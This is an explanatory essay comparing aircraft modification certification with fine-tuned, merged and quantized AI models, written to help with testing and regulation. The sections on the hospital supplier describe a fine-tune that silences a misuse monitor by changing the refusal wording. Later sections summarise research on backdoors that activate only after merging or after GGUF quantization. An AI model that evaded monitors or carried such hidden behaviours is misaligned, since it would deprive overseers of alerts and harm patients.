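The pilots smelled something unusual about 53 minutes after leaving New York for Geneva. The TSB concluded that the fire had most likely started in a small area above the right rear of the cockpit ceiling, when an electrical arc ignited the plastic film covering nearby insulation blankets. The arc would not have threatened the aircraft without easily flammable material close by.

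It is less certain which wires produced the arc. Investigators recovered 20 pieces of wire and cable with arc damage, eight of them from the entertainment system. One of the system's power cables had arced where the fire probably began, and the TSB thought this happened at about the time the fire started. But it could not conclude that this arc started the fire. At least one other wire was probably involved, and it could have belonged to either the entertainment system or the aircraft. *Swissair 111* (Steenblik, 2003) reports that investigators never found it. CBS News' *No Chance In '98 Swissair Crash* says the spark "most likely" started in the entertainment system's wiring, which is more than the investigators established.

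The entertainment system may have helped to start the fire, but if it did, the cause was damaged wiring, not incompatibility. The TSB found no link between the system's connection to AC Bus 2 and the start or spread of the fire. The pilots used the cabin switch 13 minutes after they first noticed the smell, when the fire was already well established. Aircraft systems began to fail less than half a minute later. The TSB calculated that the pilots could not have landed safely even if they had begun an emergency descent as soon as they asked to divert.

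The original procedure was itself hazardous, because the cabin switch also stopped the air recirculation fans. Vic Gerden, who led the investigation, told Steenblik that this reversed the airflow above the ceiling and drew the fire forward towards the cockpit. A change can therefore be compatible with the original's procedures and still be unsafe because the procedures are flawed.

### Recommendation A03-04 and Canada's refusal

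In March 2003 the TSB recommended that regulators require "a level of quantitative analysis" for every system installed under an STC. The analysis was meant to ensure that the system fits the aircraft's certified procedures, such as switching off electrical loads in an emergency. The TSB's file on this recommendation, A03-04, records the responses of Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, over the next 17 years.

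Transport Canada rejected the TSB's recommendation in June 2003. It did not agree that every system needed a quantitative assessment, and it considered the existing rules adequate. It offered to write guidance and to train its engineers and industry delegates, with particular attention to "non-essential, non-required" systems. The TSB rated this response unsatisfactory and suggested that Transport Canada might have misunderstood what "a level of quantitative analysis" meant.

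In 2004 Transport Canada explained its practice in more detail. It might require quantitative analysis for optional equipment installed in the cockpit or connected to required systems, but it would examine equipment for passengers' convenience less closely. The TSB raised the rating to "satisfactory in part", while warning that some risk would remain. After the TSB reopened the dormant file in May 2019, Transport Canada agreed with the recommendation in principle, but still rejected quantitative analysis for every system and planned no further work. In March 2020 the TSB closed the file, still rated satisfactory in part, because it judged that guidance published since the crash had reduced the risk enough. For example, a Canadian circular from 2006 calls for a means of removing power from entertainment systems, and for connecting them to buses that do not supply systems needed for safe flight.

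Transport Canada had a point about numbers, because calculating how often the entertainment system might fail would not have revealed a problem that existed even when the system worked normally. Somebody could have found it on the ground by turning off the cabin switch and checking whether the screens stayed on. But Transport Canada's way of deciding which systems need closer analysis also has a weakness. On paper, the Swissair system was equipment for passengers' convenience, so a reviewer would have seen the need for closer analysis only after noticing its new connection to AC Bus 2, which everyone missed.

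The 2006 circular should prevent the same mistake with another entertainment system, but the next incompatible change may involve different equipment and a different procedure. A better rule would require a check that every STC is compatible with the aircraft's existing safety procedures, however harmless the equipment seems, but let the amount of calculation vary by case. This would address much of the TSB's concern without requiring a probability analysis for equipment as simple as a reading lamp.

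### A wrapper that leaves out a filter

AI products can have the same problem, because a developer may rely on safeguards outside the model. Suppose an original developer finds that its base model answers 4% of a set of harmful requests. In its safety argument, it also counts on a separate filter, which reads each request and answer together and blocks 95% of the harmful answers that the model gives. The rate for the two combined is:

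0.04 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.002, or 0.2%

The hospital supplier downloads the model and intends to use the filter too. But the supplier's requests include patients' records, which are too long for the filter to process, so the supplier leaves the filter out of the wrapper. Hollingsead had a similar and equally understandable reason for moving the power units.

If the supplier's other changes make no difference, the product will now answer 4% of those harmful requests, 20 times the rate in the developer's argument. Separate checks by the supplier could still find nothing wrong, because the model file is identical to the original, the prescribing tool works as designed, and the developer's results for the model alone remain true.

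To avoid this mistake, the supplier must be told:

- that the safety argument depends on a filter, and what the filter blocks;
- which results the developer measured with the filter running, and what they were without it;
- what the filter cannot handle, such as long records;
- how well a replacement would have to perform on the same test.

If the developer publishes only the 0.2% figure, the supplier cannot tell that it depends on a missing part. With the separate figures, the supplier could shorten the records, find another filter, or test whether its product is safe enough without one. The 95% also has to be measured on harmful answers that this model actually gave, because a filter may do well on obvious examples and miss the subtler ones that the model fails to refuse.

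### A fine-tune that silences a monitor

A fine-tune can disable a safeguard that the original developer does not know about. Suppose the hospital uses another company's monitor to detect staff who try to misuse the assistant, for instance to obtain controlled drugs. The assistant will probably refuse such a person several times before they find a request that works. The monitor therefore counts refusals, which it recognises by the base model's usual phrases, and alerts a security officer when one user receives five in an hour.

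The supplier then fine-tunes the model on clinical notes, and the model learns to write like a ward doctor. It now refuses requests by writing "not indicated" instead of saying that it cannot help. It refuses as many harmful requests as before, so it passes the supplier's refusal tests, but the monitor no longer counts any of these refusals. The fine-tuning might also weaken the refusals themselves, as it did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A dishonest user would then succeed sooner, and the monitor would have even fewer refusals to count.

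In both cases the security officer receives no alerts and assumes nobody is misusing the assistant. If the entertainment system had been producing the smoke, pilots on the MD-11 could have made a similar error by turning off the cabin switch, seeing the smoke continue, and looking for the source somewhere else.

To avoid this, the hospital or the monitor's maker must tell the supplier that the monitor exists, which phrases it looks for, and how many refusals trigger an alert. Even perfect documentation from the original developer would not contain this information. If the hospital prefers to keep the details secret, since they would also help somebody avoid detection, it can run the test itself by sending a series of harmful requests through the fine-tuned product and checking that the security officer receives an alert. The supplier would then have to tell the hospital about each new fine-tune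 before releasing it, so that the hospital knows to repeat the test.

Information alone may not be enough, however. Hollingsead's engineers described the cabin buses' emergency role in their own draft but still overlooked it when they changed the design. The supplier should therefore keep a list of the safeguards that the developer, the hospital and its own engineers rely on, and test each one on the finished product after every change. To test the filter, the supplier could simply send a harmful answer through the complete system, with a patient record of realistic length attached, and check whether anything blocks it.

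## Combined modifications, updates and faults found after approval

The hospital supplier can test every safeguard after each of its own changes, but another firm may have altered the model first, and the hospital may alter the product afterwards. Airliners also often carry modifications from several companies, each with its own STC and evidence, and those companies may never have considered those modifications in combination.

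### How two approved changes can overload one wing

Winglets, the upturned tips on many wings, add lift near the end of the wing and so bend it more. An STC that lets an aircraft take off at a higher weight also bends the wing more. Suppose that at one point the original wing has 110% of the strength the rules require, and that each change adds 6% to the stress there. The margins of safety would be:

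- Winglets alone: 1.10 ÷ 1.06 − 1 = +0.04
- Extra weight alone: 1.10 ÷ 1.06 − 1 = +0.04
- Both together: 1.10 ÷ 1.12 − 1 = −0.02

Both firms calculated correctly, but each started from the original wing, and an aircraft with both changes does not comply.

Some conflicts between modifications are easier to see. *How Do I Determine Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) Compatibility?*, a leaflet from the FAA's Anchorage office, gives the example of a small aircraft whose skis and larger propeller together leave too little propeller clearance.

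### The 2003 working group report

After the investigation of the converted 727s, the FAA asked an industry group, the Airworthiness Assurance Working Group, to study combinations of structural STCs. The FAA's *Multiple Complex Supplemental Type Certificate Modification* (2001) set the task, and the group, with co-chairs from Boeing and Delta Air Lines, reported in January 2003. It called an STC "complex" if it does either of two things:

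- alters the static or fatigue loads on a significant part of the structure;
- changes the maintenance instructions, the flight manual, or the weight and balance manual.

An STC can be complex even if it doesn't change the aircraft's structure. For example, an operator can sometimes get approval for a higher weight by restricting where the aircraft's centre of gravity may lie, and the higher weight increases the loads on unaltered parts.

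The group found that an applicant generally had to establish what was already on the first aircraft it modified, but nobody had to do this for the second. An STC names the aircraft models it covers but not individual aircraft, which can differ considerably after years of repairs and modifications. In one of the group's examples, which would apply directly to the antenna firm, an operator buys an STC for a large antenna and plans to install it on an aircraft that already has a cargo conversion.

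The standard wording on STCs made the installer responsible for checking that the change did no harm. The group objected that installers were usually the least able to do this. Installers can see what is on the aircraft but lack the engineering data to work out how the changes affect each other, so in practice they check whether the parts fit and function.

The group wanted the operator, the installer and the STC holder to share the responsibility. The operator would supply the aircraft's records, and the installer would inspect the aircraft for unrecorded repairs and changes. The STC holder, which has the data, would then decide whether its evidence still applied. The group also recommended that applicants identify complex STCs and list the regions of the aircraft that each one affects. It asked the FAA to review seven kinds of existing modification, including winglets, extra fuel tanks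 and cargo conversions.

### What the FAA adopted

The FAA closed the task in March 2004 and passed the report to its specialists. It accepted some of the report's reasoning, and FAA (2005) concluded that design approval holders and operators must share responsibility for certain safety issues in the existing fleet. FAA records link the group's task to a December 2007 rule on damage tolerance data, which show how long a cracked structure stays strong enough for inspectors to find the crack. The resulting regulations, in *Title 14 Part 26*, include a section for STC holders.

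The group's proposed category was less successful. AIN's *Complex STC proposal might have wide effect* (2007) reported that the FAA was proposing a policy for complex STCs, but the STC sections of part 21 still do not distinguish them from other STCs.

The FAA also left the compatibility check with the installer. The FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016) confirms that every STC for more than one aircraft must tell the installer to determine whether the change is compatible with earlier changes. The document, which the FAA lists as active, gives installers engineering guidance for that decision. The Anchorage leaflet states that the installer, not the agency, is responsible for this check.

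The FAA's *STC Compatibility* (2017), a set of training slides, lists further warnings about combined changes: a Canadian notice from 1998, three recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 2012, and an FAA magazine article about the "Frankenplane". Guidance may help an installer recognise when to call an engineer, but it does not supply the missing data, so the group's objection still largely holds.

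### Stacked, merged and quantized models

Stacked adapters are the closest AI equivalent to two STCs on one wing. If W is a set of the base model's weights, and two firms have each trained an adapter, a user who loads both gets:

W′ = W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

The first firm tested W + ΔW₁ and the second tested W + ΔW₂. Neither tested the combined model, W′. Suppose the base model prompts for a child's missing weight 99% of the time, and this falls to 97% with either an adapter for ward abbreviations or one that shortens the model's answers. With both adapters, the rate could be 95%, as it would be if the losses added up, or it could be 60%. The losses may not add up because each layer of the model works on the output of the layer before, so the second adapter acts on signals that the first has already changed. Only a test of the combination would show the true rate.

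Adapter makers cannot test every combination. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more. But the firm that chooses a combination can test it with little effort, so the installer's check is more reasonable for AI than for aircraft. The firm still needs to know which behaviours to test. The working group's idea of listing affected regions would help if each modifier listed the behaviours it had changed or relied on and shared its tests.

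A merged model can be unsafe even when both originals pass their tests. In *From Purity to Peril* (2025), researchers trained models to look harmless separately but to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, once merged. The trigger worked no better than chance before merging and up to nearly 100% of the time afterwards. A merged model therefore cannot be certified on the originals' results alone, although the experiment does not show how often merging causes harm by accident.

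The evidence on quantization is more mixed. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that 4-bit versions largely kept the trustworthiness of the original models, while 3-bit versions were significantly less trustworthy. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision but misbehave after a user converts it to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. In one scenario, insecure code was 88.7 percentage points more common after conversion. A short comparison may be enough for a routine 4-bit copy of a well-known model, but the firm has to run that comparison on the quantized file.

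Small losses can also add up when a fine-tuned model is fine-tuned again, so if the hospital supplier starts from another company's medical model, it should compare its product with both that model and the original base model.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Checking compatibility with earlier changes requires knowing what they were. Aircraft have maintenance records, but the working group still wanted someone to look for undocumented repairs. On Hugging Face, users who upload a modified model can name the model it came from, but the library relies on them to do so accurately.

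Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the site and traced which were derived from which. A derived model's documentation tended to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Firms may therefore know less about a model the more times it has been modified, even though they have more changes to account for.

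Tests can identify some models' ancestors when the records are missing. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. The method requires only the ability to query the models. On more than 600 models, it found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of its identifications were correct.

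If a developer discovered a dangerous fault in a base model with 1,000 unrecorded descendants, a test with those error rates would miss 100 to 200 of them. It would also wrongly identify roughly 40 to 100 unrelated models as descendants, and more in a library where unrelated models greatly outnumber descendants. The test is accurate enough to decide whom to warn, but not to establish by itself that a firm copied a model or must withdraw its product. The largest models in the experiment had four billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for the supplier's 70-billion-parameter model.

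### Duties after approval

Aviation regulators assume that testing will miss some faults, and they impose continuing duties on anyone who holds a design approval.

Section 21.3 of the eCFR, which covers fault reports, lists 13 kinds of occurrence, including fires, engine failures and flight control malfunctions that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. An STC holder must report a failure of its own product that it determines has caused one of these. It must also report a defect that could cause one if the defective part has already left its quality system. It need not report failures caused by improper maintenance or those that somebody else has already reported.

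Section 21.50 requires the holder to give owners a complete set of maintenance instructions and to make later changes available to everyone who has to follow them. If cracks appear around the antenna sooner than the firm expected, for example, the firm can shorten the interval between inspections, though making the new interval compulsory is the FAA's job.

The FAA handles faults found after approval mainly through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. A directive applies to every aircraft of the affected design under the agency's authority, whoever modified it. Owners may not fly an aircraft that does not comply, and the FAA can identify them from the aircraft register.

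These duties can be met only if the holder still exists and is competent. The working group's report to the FAA noted that US rules let a holder transfer an STC to any person, regardless of capability. The new holder took over the duty to report failures. European rules required the new holder to be an approved design organisation with all the records and a system for investigating faults.

If the holder disappears, the FAA can still issue a directive, but there may be no company to design the correction. In 2026 the FAA announced that it would designate 30 STCs as abandoned unless it received a response by 17 August, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Abandons 30 Aviation Certs, Shares Data Freely*. The FAA could then release their engineering data under the law on inactive certificates, and another firm could use the data to keep the modified aircraft flying.

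### The Tamarack winglets

A dispute over winglets on small business jets shows how these duties apply in practice, and how hard it can be to establish whether a modification caused an accident. Tamarack Aerospace Group, an Idaho company, designed winglets for the Cessna CitationJet family. The winglets add about six feet to the wingspan. To avoid overloading the wing, Tamarack added a small surface near each tip that deflects automatically, a system it calls Atlas. According to EASA's *Flight Controls* (2019), a British firm, Cranfield Aerospace Solutions, held the European STC, while Tamarack was the manufacturer. The FAA validated the European approval and issued its own STC in December 2016.

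The two surfaces should move together. If only one deploys, the aircraft rolls.

On 30 November 2018, a CitationJet took off from Jeffersonville, Indiana, with a pilot and two passengers. A workshop had installed Atlas on the aircraft six months earlier. It was climbing through cloud on autopilot when it began to roll left at about 5 degrees per second. The autopilot disconnected three seconds later. The pilot radioed that he could not regain control, and the aircraft hit the ground about 35 seconds after the roll began, killing all three people on board.

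#### The 2019 groundings

Authorities received reports of five other uncommanded rolls on aircraft with Atlas between February 2018 and April 2019. The pilots recovered each time. In March 2019 Cranfield and Tamarack issued a service bulletin, in which they explained that a surface could stay deployed if its control unit lost power. The remedy was to add strips to the edge of each surface so that the airflow would push it back to neutral.

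EASA's emergency directive of 19 April let operators fly for up to 100 hours with the system disabled, under certain limits. On 24 May the FAA grounded all 76 US aircraft, with a placard in each cockpit prohibiting flight. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc. Airplanes* (2019) explains why the agency did not accept Cranfield's method of disabling the system, which included holding the movable surfaces in place with tape. Nobody had sufficiently tested how the tape would withstand weather and fatigue, or what would happen if it came loose. The FAA treated the temporary fix as another design change that needed its own evidence, and the same rule is sensible for an emergency patch to an AI model.

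Tamarack maintained that two earlier bulletins had already solved the problem, according to AIN's *FAA Grounds Tamarack Atlas-equipped CJs* (2019). The FAA lifted the restrictions on 10 July for operators that complied with a new bulletin, which mainly required them to confirm or complete the work in the earlier two. Tamarack was therefore largely right about the remedy. But the FAA had a reason to insist on verification, because a bulletin protects an aircraft only if the work has been done.

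#### A finding and its reversal

NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2021) blamed the accident on the left surface deploying by itself for unknown reasons. Tamarack rejected this within days, maintaining that its winglets had been fully operational, as AviationPros' *Tamarack Aerospace Group Strongly Disputes Findings of Probable Cause* (2021) reports. It petitioned the board to reconsider in January 2022. AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* (2024) sets out the arguments:

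| Evidence | NTSB in 2021 | Tamarack's objection | NTSB in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks inside the left actuator | The surface was fully up at impact | The actuator was only partly extended | Marks match several positions, and nobody can tell which came first |
| Six bent connector pins | They might have interrupted the power | The impact bent them | The impact may have bent them, but so may manufacture or maintenance |
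| Autopilot disconnecting at about 30 degrees of bank | Part of the sequence that followed the roll | Its limits were 45 degrees of bank and a roll of 10 degrees per second, so an Atlas failure could not have caused this | The estimated roll rate is too uncertain to exclude it |
| A similar roll in Britain in April 2019 | One of five on aircraft with Atlas | A loose screw caused it, and the Indiana aircraft showed no such fault | Removed from the analysis to avoid implying a link |

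The board granted the petition in part. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2024) gives the probable cause as the pilot's inability to regain control after a left roll that began for undetermined reasons. Tamarack's president welcomed this as a reversal and called the winglets safe and reliable. However, the board found only that there was too little evidence to say Atlas had failed, not that Atlas had worked properly.

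Some evidence still suggests that the modification caused the accident. The board found no reports of uncommanded rolls on these Cessna jets when they did not have Atlas. But a full failure in certification tests had produced a roll of more than 20 degrees per second, four times the rate in the accident, and the test pilot had recovered. The five incidents are good evidence that Atlas could cause a roll, but weaker evidence that it caused the roll in this accident.

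More data might have settled the dispute. The aircraft had no flight data recorder, and the rules did not require one. Atlas did not record its own faults or the position of its surfaces. Investigators therefore had to infer the sequence of events from position broadcasts, cockpit audio and scratches on the metal.

The FAA could ground the fleet without knowing the cause of the accident because it only had to find an unsafe condition likely to exist on other aircraft of the same design. The incidents in which pilots had recovered were enough evidence of such a condition. If the FAA had waited for investigators to establish a cause, it would still not have acted by 2024, when the NTSB concluded that it could not determine one.

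#### A fault that Tamarack found itself

The reporting duty worked better later. While improving the system's reliability, Tamarack discovered that if one small electronic part failed, Atlas could stop reducing loads and the cockpit warning would not light. A pilot could then exceed the wing's limit load without knowing that the protection was gone. No aircraft had suffered this failure, but Tamarack reported the design deficiency under section 21.3.

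The FAA responded with a directive that took effect in October 2024 and covered 148 US aircraft. Mechanics had to add placards that make the surfaces easier to see at night, and pilots had to check before taxiing that both surfaces move. The agency put the cost at $147.50 per aircraft. Tamarack considered the failure remote and objected to the statement that the condition was "likely" to exist on other aircraft. The FAA replied that this wording refers to whether other aircraft share the design problem, not to how often the part will fail.

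The hospital could run a similar check each morning. Ordinary software could repeat the supplier's test by giving the filter a known harmful answer, and keep the prescribing tool switched off unless the filter blocks that answer.

### When the base model changes or disappears

An original developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model has no equivalent of an airworthiness directive. It can publish a corrected version, but it usually does not know who has the old one and cannot make them replace it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them almost immediately, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and some uploaded copies. A firm that had fine-tuned it would have learned of the missed test only by following the news.

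With interface access, by contrast, the developer can correct the model for everyone at once, but the correction may alter behaviour that the supplier has tested and relies on. Retiring the model is worse for the supplier, which loses both its product and the ability to rerun its tests. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down its older GPT-3 base models and the versions that customers had fine-tuned from them. It had given six months' notice and told customers to fine-tune a newer model instead. Customers could reuse their training data, but their test results applied to a model they could no longer run. Access can also end for reasons outside the developer's control, as it did for two of Anthropic's models under the export controls of June 2026.

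A supplier should therefore treat a new base model as a new starting point and repeat its tests. Any contractual promise of continued access to the old model should last long enough for the supplier to finish them. If a patient has been harmed, the supplier also needs the old model to compare with its product during the investigation.

### Fault reports that go to the wrong party

Current duties to report AI incidents fall mainly on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The hospital supplier does not develop such models, and a wrong dose for one child is not the sort of catastrophe SB 53 addresses.

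If the product counts as a medical device in the United States, the hospital has ten working days to report any death or serious injury linked to it. The hospital must report deaths to both the FDA and the device's manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The supplier, as manufacturer, generally has 30 days to report to the FDA. These rules don't specifically require either of them to tell the original developer of the model inside the device.

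Suppose five suppliers use the same base model, and it sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. Each receives one complaint, suspects its own fine-tuning and corrects only its own product, so nobody sees that all five share the fault. Aviation authorities could connect the Atlas incidents because they received the reports from different operators. The cause was not obvious to the people on board, and one of the five pilots assumed that his autopilot had malfunctioned.

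The supplier could reduce this risk by telling the developer about any fault that also appears in the unmodified base model, and the developer could then warn its other customers. Both would need records good enough to reproduce the fault. For each draft prescription, the product should store the exact model version, any adapters, the standing instructions, the filter's decision, and the input and output, with patients' details suitably protected. Atlas had no such record, and after more than five years of investigation and argument the NTSB could not determine why the aircraft rolled.

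## Who checks the modifier's work

The FAA is responsible for STCs, but private engineers often judge the evidence behind them, and sometimes a private company issues the certificate. US law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates. The FAA's *DAS, DOA, and SFAR 36 Authorization Procedures* (2002) calls such an authorisation a privilege, so even a qualified company has no right to one.

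### Designees and delegated organisations

A designated engineering representative is an engineer whom the FAA appoints to approve technical data in a specialty such as structures or electrical systems. Some representatives work for a manufacturer and approve only its data, while others are consultants. The antenna firm could hire a consultant to approve its stress analysis, but the FAA would still issue the STC.

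Designated alteration stations had wider powers and could issue STCs themselves, within limits. They could be repair stations, airlines or manufacturers. The FAA introduced them in October 1965 because modifiers were waiting too long for STCs, according to its *Designated Alteration Station Authorization Procedures*. Santa Barbara Aerospace, which certified the Swissair entertainment system, was one of them.

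A station's engineers needed at least eight years of specialised experience, although a degree could replace four of those years. The FAA approved the station's procedure manual, audited it, and reviewed the plan for each project. FAA engineers were supposed to examine the data themselves if the station had not yet shown that it could do similar work, or if its earlier approvals had led to problems in service.

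Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) replaced these stations. It allows a company "to act as a representative of the Administrator", according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016). A company with an STC ODA sets up a unit of employees or contractors who make the findings and issue certificates within agreed limits. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors supervises the unit. About 75 organisations hold an ODA of some type, according to a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, *FAA's lethargic Aircraft Certification must have IMMEDIATE HELP*. The FAA publishes a directory of holders and their functions, according to *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, so an airline can check whether a firm may approve the modification it is selling.

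Under all these arrangements, the company seeking approval pays for the checking, either as the checker's employer or as its client.

### The case for delegation and the case against

The main argument for delegation is the FAA's workload. The agency issued 4,173 STCs from 2013 to 2017 (Department of Transportation, 2020), or about 835 a year. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, argues that delegation lets the agency concentrate its limited resources. Delegated engineers may also know more about the technology, since somebody who certifies antennas all year will probably understand them better than an FAA engineer who sees one occasionally. A company with its own unit also doesn't have to wait for the agency to make every finding.

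However, an applicant that dislikes a strict consultant can hire a different one next time, and an ODA unit's members may work for the same company as the designers they check. The FAA can withdraw the company's authorisation, which gives the company a strong reason to protect its reputation, but only if the FAA is likely to notice poor work.

Delegated engineers may also know the modification well but not know enough about the original aircraft. To address this, the alteration station rules required applicants to show that they had enough of the original design data or had developed enough data themselves. The freighter conversions show what can happen when nobody requires this evidence.

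The FAA acknowledged in its 1999 rule on the Boeing 727 floors that its office "may not review all details regarding compliance with the appropriate regulations", because designees may approve data. An STC is therefore not evidence that an FAA engineer examined any particular part of the design.

In a 2017 report, *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"*, unions representing FAA staff warned against taking the agency's engineers out of the "critical path" of certification. The unions had jobs to protect, but auditors also found weaknesses in how the FAA staffed its oversight. A joint government and industry report had urged the FAA to expand ODA (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015), but according to the audit's summary in *Audit Reports*, the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to supervise the programme. Its staffing model lacked detailed data on the size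 of each company and the complexity of its projects.

Delegation can also create more paperwork than it saves. Draft slides on the FAA (2023) website quote a manufacturer as having "less delegation now than we did before". According to the slides, one Cessna jet approved through the standard process in 2004 had a 24-page certification plan, while another approved that year under an older form of delegation had a 336-page plan. Two aircraft are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator that no longer attends the meetings will probably want more in writing.

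### Reforms since 2020

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised concerns about how much the FAA had delegated to manufacturers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Except in routine matters, the act bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical features of large airliners until it has validated the assumptions about how people will behave. This rule also applies to supplemental type certificates, but it might still not have covered the Swissair entertainment system, because nobody considered that system critical.

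The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes further changes. ODA holders must investigate every allegation of interference with a unit member's work and report the results to the FAA. Unit members can speak freely to FAA officials at any time. In October 2021 the agency told its staff to approve or reject each new unit member at companies with a type certificate ODA, and to assign expert advisers to the teams overseeing Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. A 2024 law added ethics training for manufacturers' delegated employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization* (2024). Several of these measures target manufacturers, although a modifier's delegated staff can come under the same pressure.

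The same law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024), required an independent study of the future of type certification. *Certification Publications*, a list from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), dates the resulting report by the MITRE Corporation to November 2025. The study's scope included a risk-based model for certification, digital tools, faster corrective action and practices the FAA could adopt from other authorities.

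Manufacturers want more delegation. GAMA proposes letting ODA holders carry out more low-risk or repetitive projects without first notifying the FAA. A bill in Congress would require the agency to issue guidance on delegation for new types of aircraft such as air taxis, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### The number of modified models

Hugging Face hosted about one million models in September 2024. By August 2025, Laufer and colleagues had published their study of 1.86 million, so it was growing by more than 2,500 models a day. At that rate, the number of models added in eight hours matched the number of STCs the FAA had issued in an average year.

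The comparison exaggerates the problem, because many of these models are experiments or duplicates that nobody sells, and some are not modifications. But the library also leaves out modified models that companies keep private or reach through a developer's interface. Nobody has to register a modified model, so there is no reliable count of those in commercial use. As a rough guide to the scale, 18,000 organisations used Microsoft's service by the end of 2023. If each released one modified product a year, the total would be more than 20 times the FAA's annual number of STCs.

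Suppose two reviewers needed two weeks for each product:

18,000 × 4 person-weeks = 72,000 person-weeks a year

At 45 working weeks a year, that would take 1,600 full-time reviewers for one service's customers. A regulator would have to decide which products to examine and whose checks to trust.

### Ways to reduce the regulator's work

Exempting small changes, as the EU's compute threshold does, is the simplest method, but it misses tiny fine-tunes that remove refusals. The alteration station rules took a better approach. Under them, FAA offices were to alert a more senior office about projects that affected load-bearing structure, substantially changed how the aircraft flew, or involved an area with a history of accidents. For AI, a regulator could ask whether the product prescribes medicines, moves money or advises children. This would still miss products that customers use in unexpected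 ways, such as a note-summarising tool that doctors come to rely on when choosing doses.

A regulator could also approve certain kinds of modification in advance. It might publish a procedure for converting a named base model to 4-bit precision, including the tests to run afterwards, and let anyone who followed it release the result. The FDA already does something similar for individual medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes and how they will be tested, and then make those changes without applying again. Advance approval suits repetitive work, but the regulator would miss faults that the prescribed tests don't cover. It could also miss conflicts between two approved procedures, just as winglets and extra weight, each approved separately, could together overload a wing.

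Under ODA, the regulator approves the modifier's process. It would examine the hospital supplier's staff, test methods and records, and then let the supplier approve its own releases. This would suit a supplier that retrains its model every month, but a sound process can still repeat a mistaken assumption in every release. The regulator would need to retest a sample of products and limit what each firm may approve. The FAA could bar an alteration station without a qualified test pilot from approving changes that needed flight tests. Similarly, a supplier without a children's pharmacist should not approve changes to children's prescriptions.

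Accredited outside evaluators would be more independent of the supplier's engineers, though the supplier would usually still pay them. In Europe the prescribing tool would probably need approval from a "notified body", a private organisation that governments authorise to assess medical devices. An outside evaluator sees the product mainly during the assessment, so it may miss a standing instruction that the hospital rewrites a month later. It may also know less about the base model than the original developer, and less about the wards than the hospital.

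It would make sense for an outside evaluator to examine the prescribing tool's first release, and for the supplier to approve the monthly updates under a process that the regulator had checked. A meeting summariser would need much less checking.

### The dispute over licensing AI evaluators

As of late 2026, the United States had no federal licence for AI evaluators. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in committee in September. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require evaluators but not license them. The table draws on the *FRONTIER Act*, on Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and on accounts of the Anthropic draft by Hashim and in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly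 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The department must approve their methods and independence | None, and the department could not set any later |
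| Payment | The developer hires the evaluator, which must disclose its funding | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the results |
| Imminent danger | The evaluator reports it within 72 hours | The evaluator reports it within 72 hours |
| Poor evaluations | The department can revoke the licence | There is no licence to revoke |

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, likes the idea of competing evaluators but wants the government to be able to revoke an evaluator's licence when its work proves unreliable. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that licensing evaluators avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

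Licensing also gives the government power over who may evaluate, and a hostile administration could abuse that power. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has since promised revisions. But the wording it specifically agreed to correct concerned overriding state laws, not the standards for evaluators.

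The FRONTIER Act has the stronger design. Developers would choose their evaluators under both proposals, but the Act's evaluators would have a licence to lose. If a model it has verified proves inadequately protected, an evaluator must lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Evaluators would therefore have good reason to put their objections in writing. As with ODA, the threat depends on a regulator with enough staff to notice bad work. The bill would also require annual reports to Congress on the market for evaluators and their independence from the AI industry.

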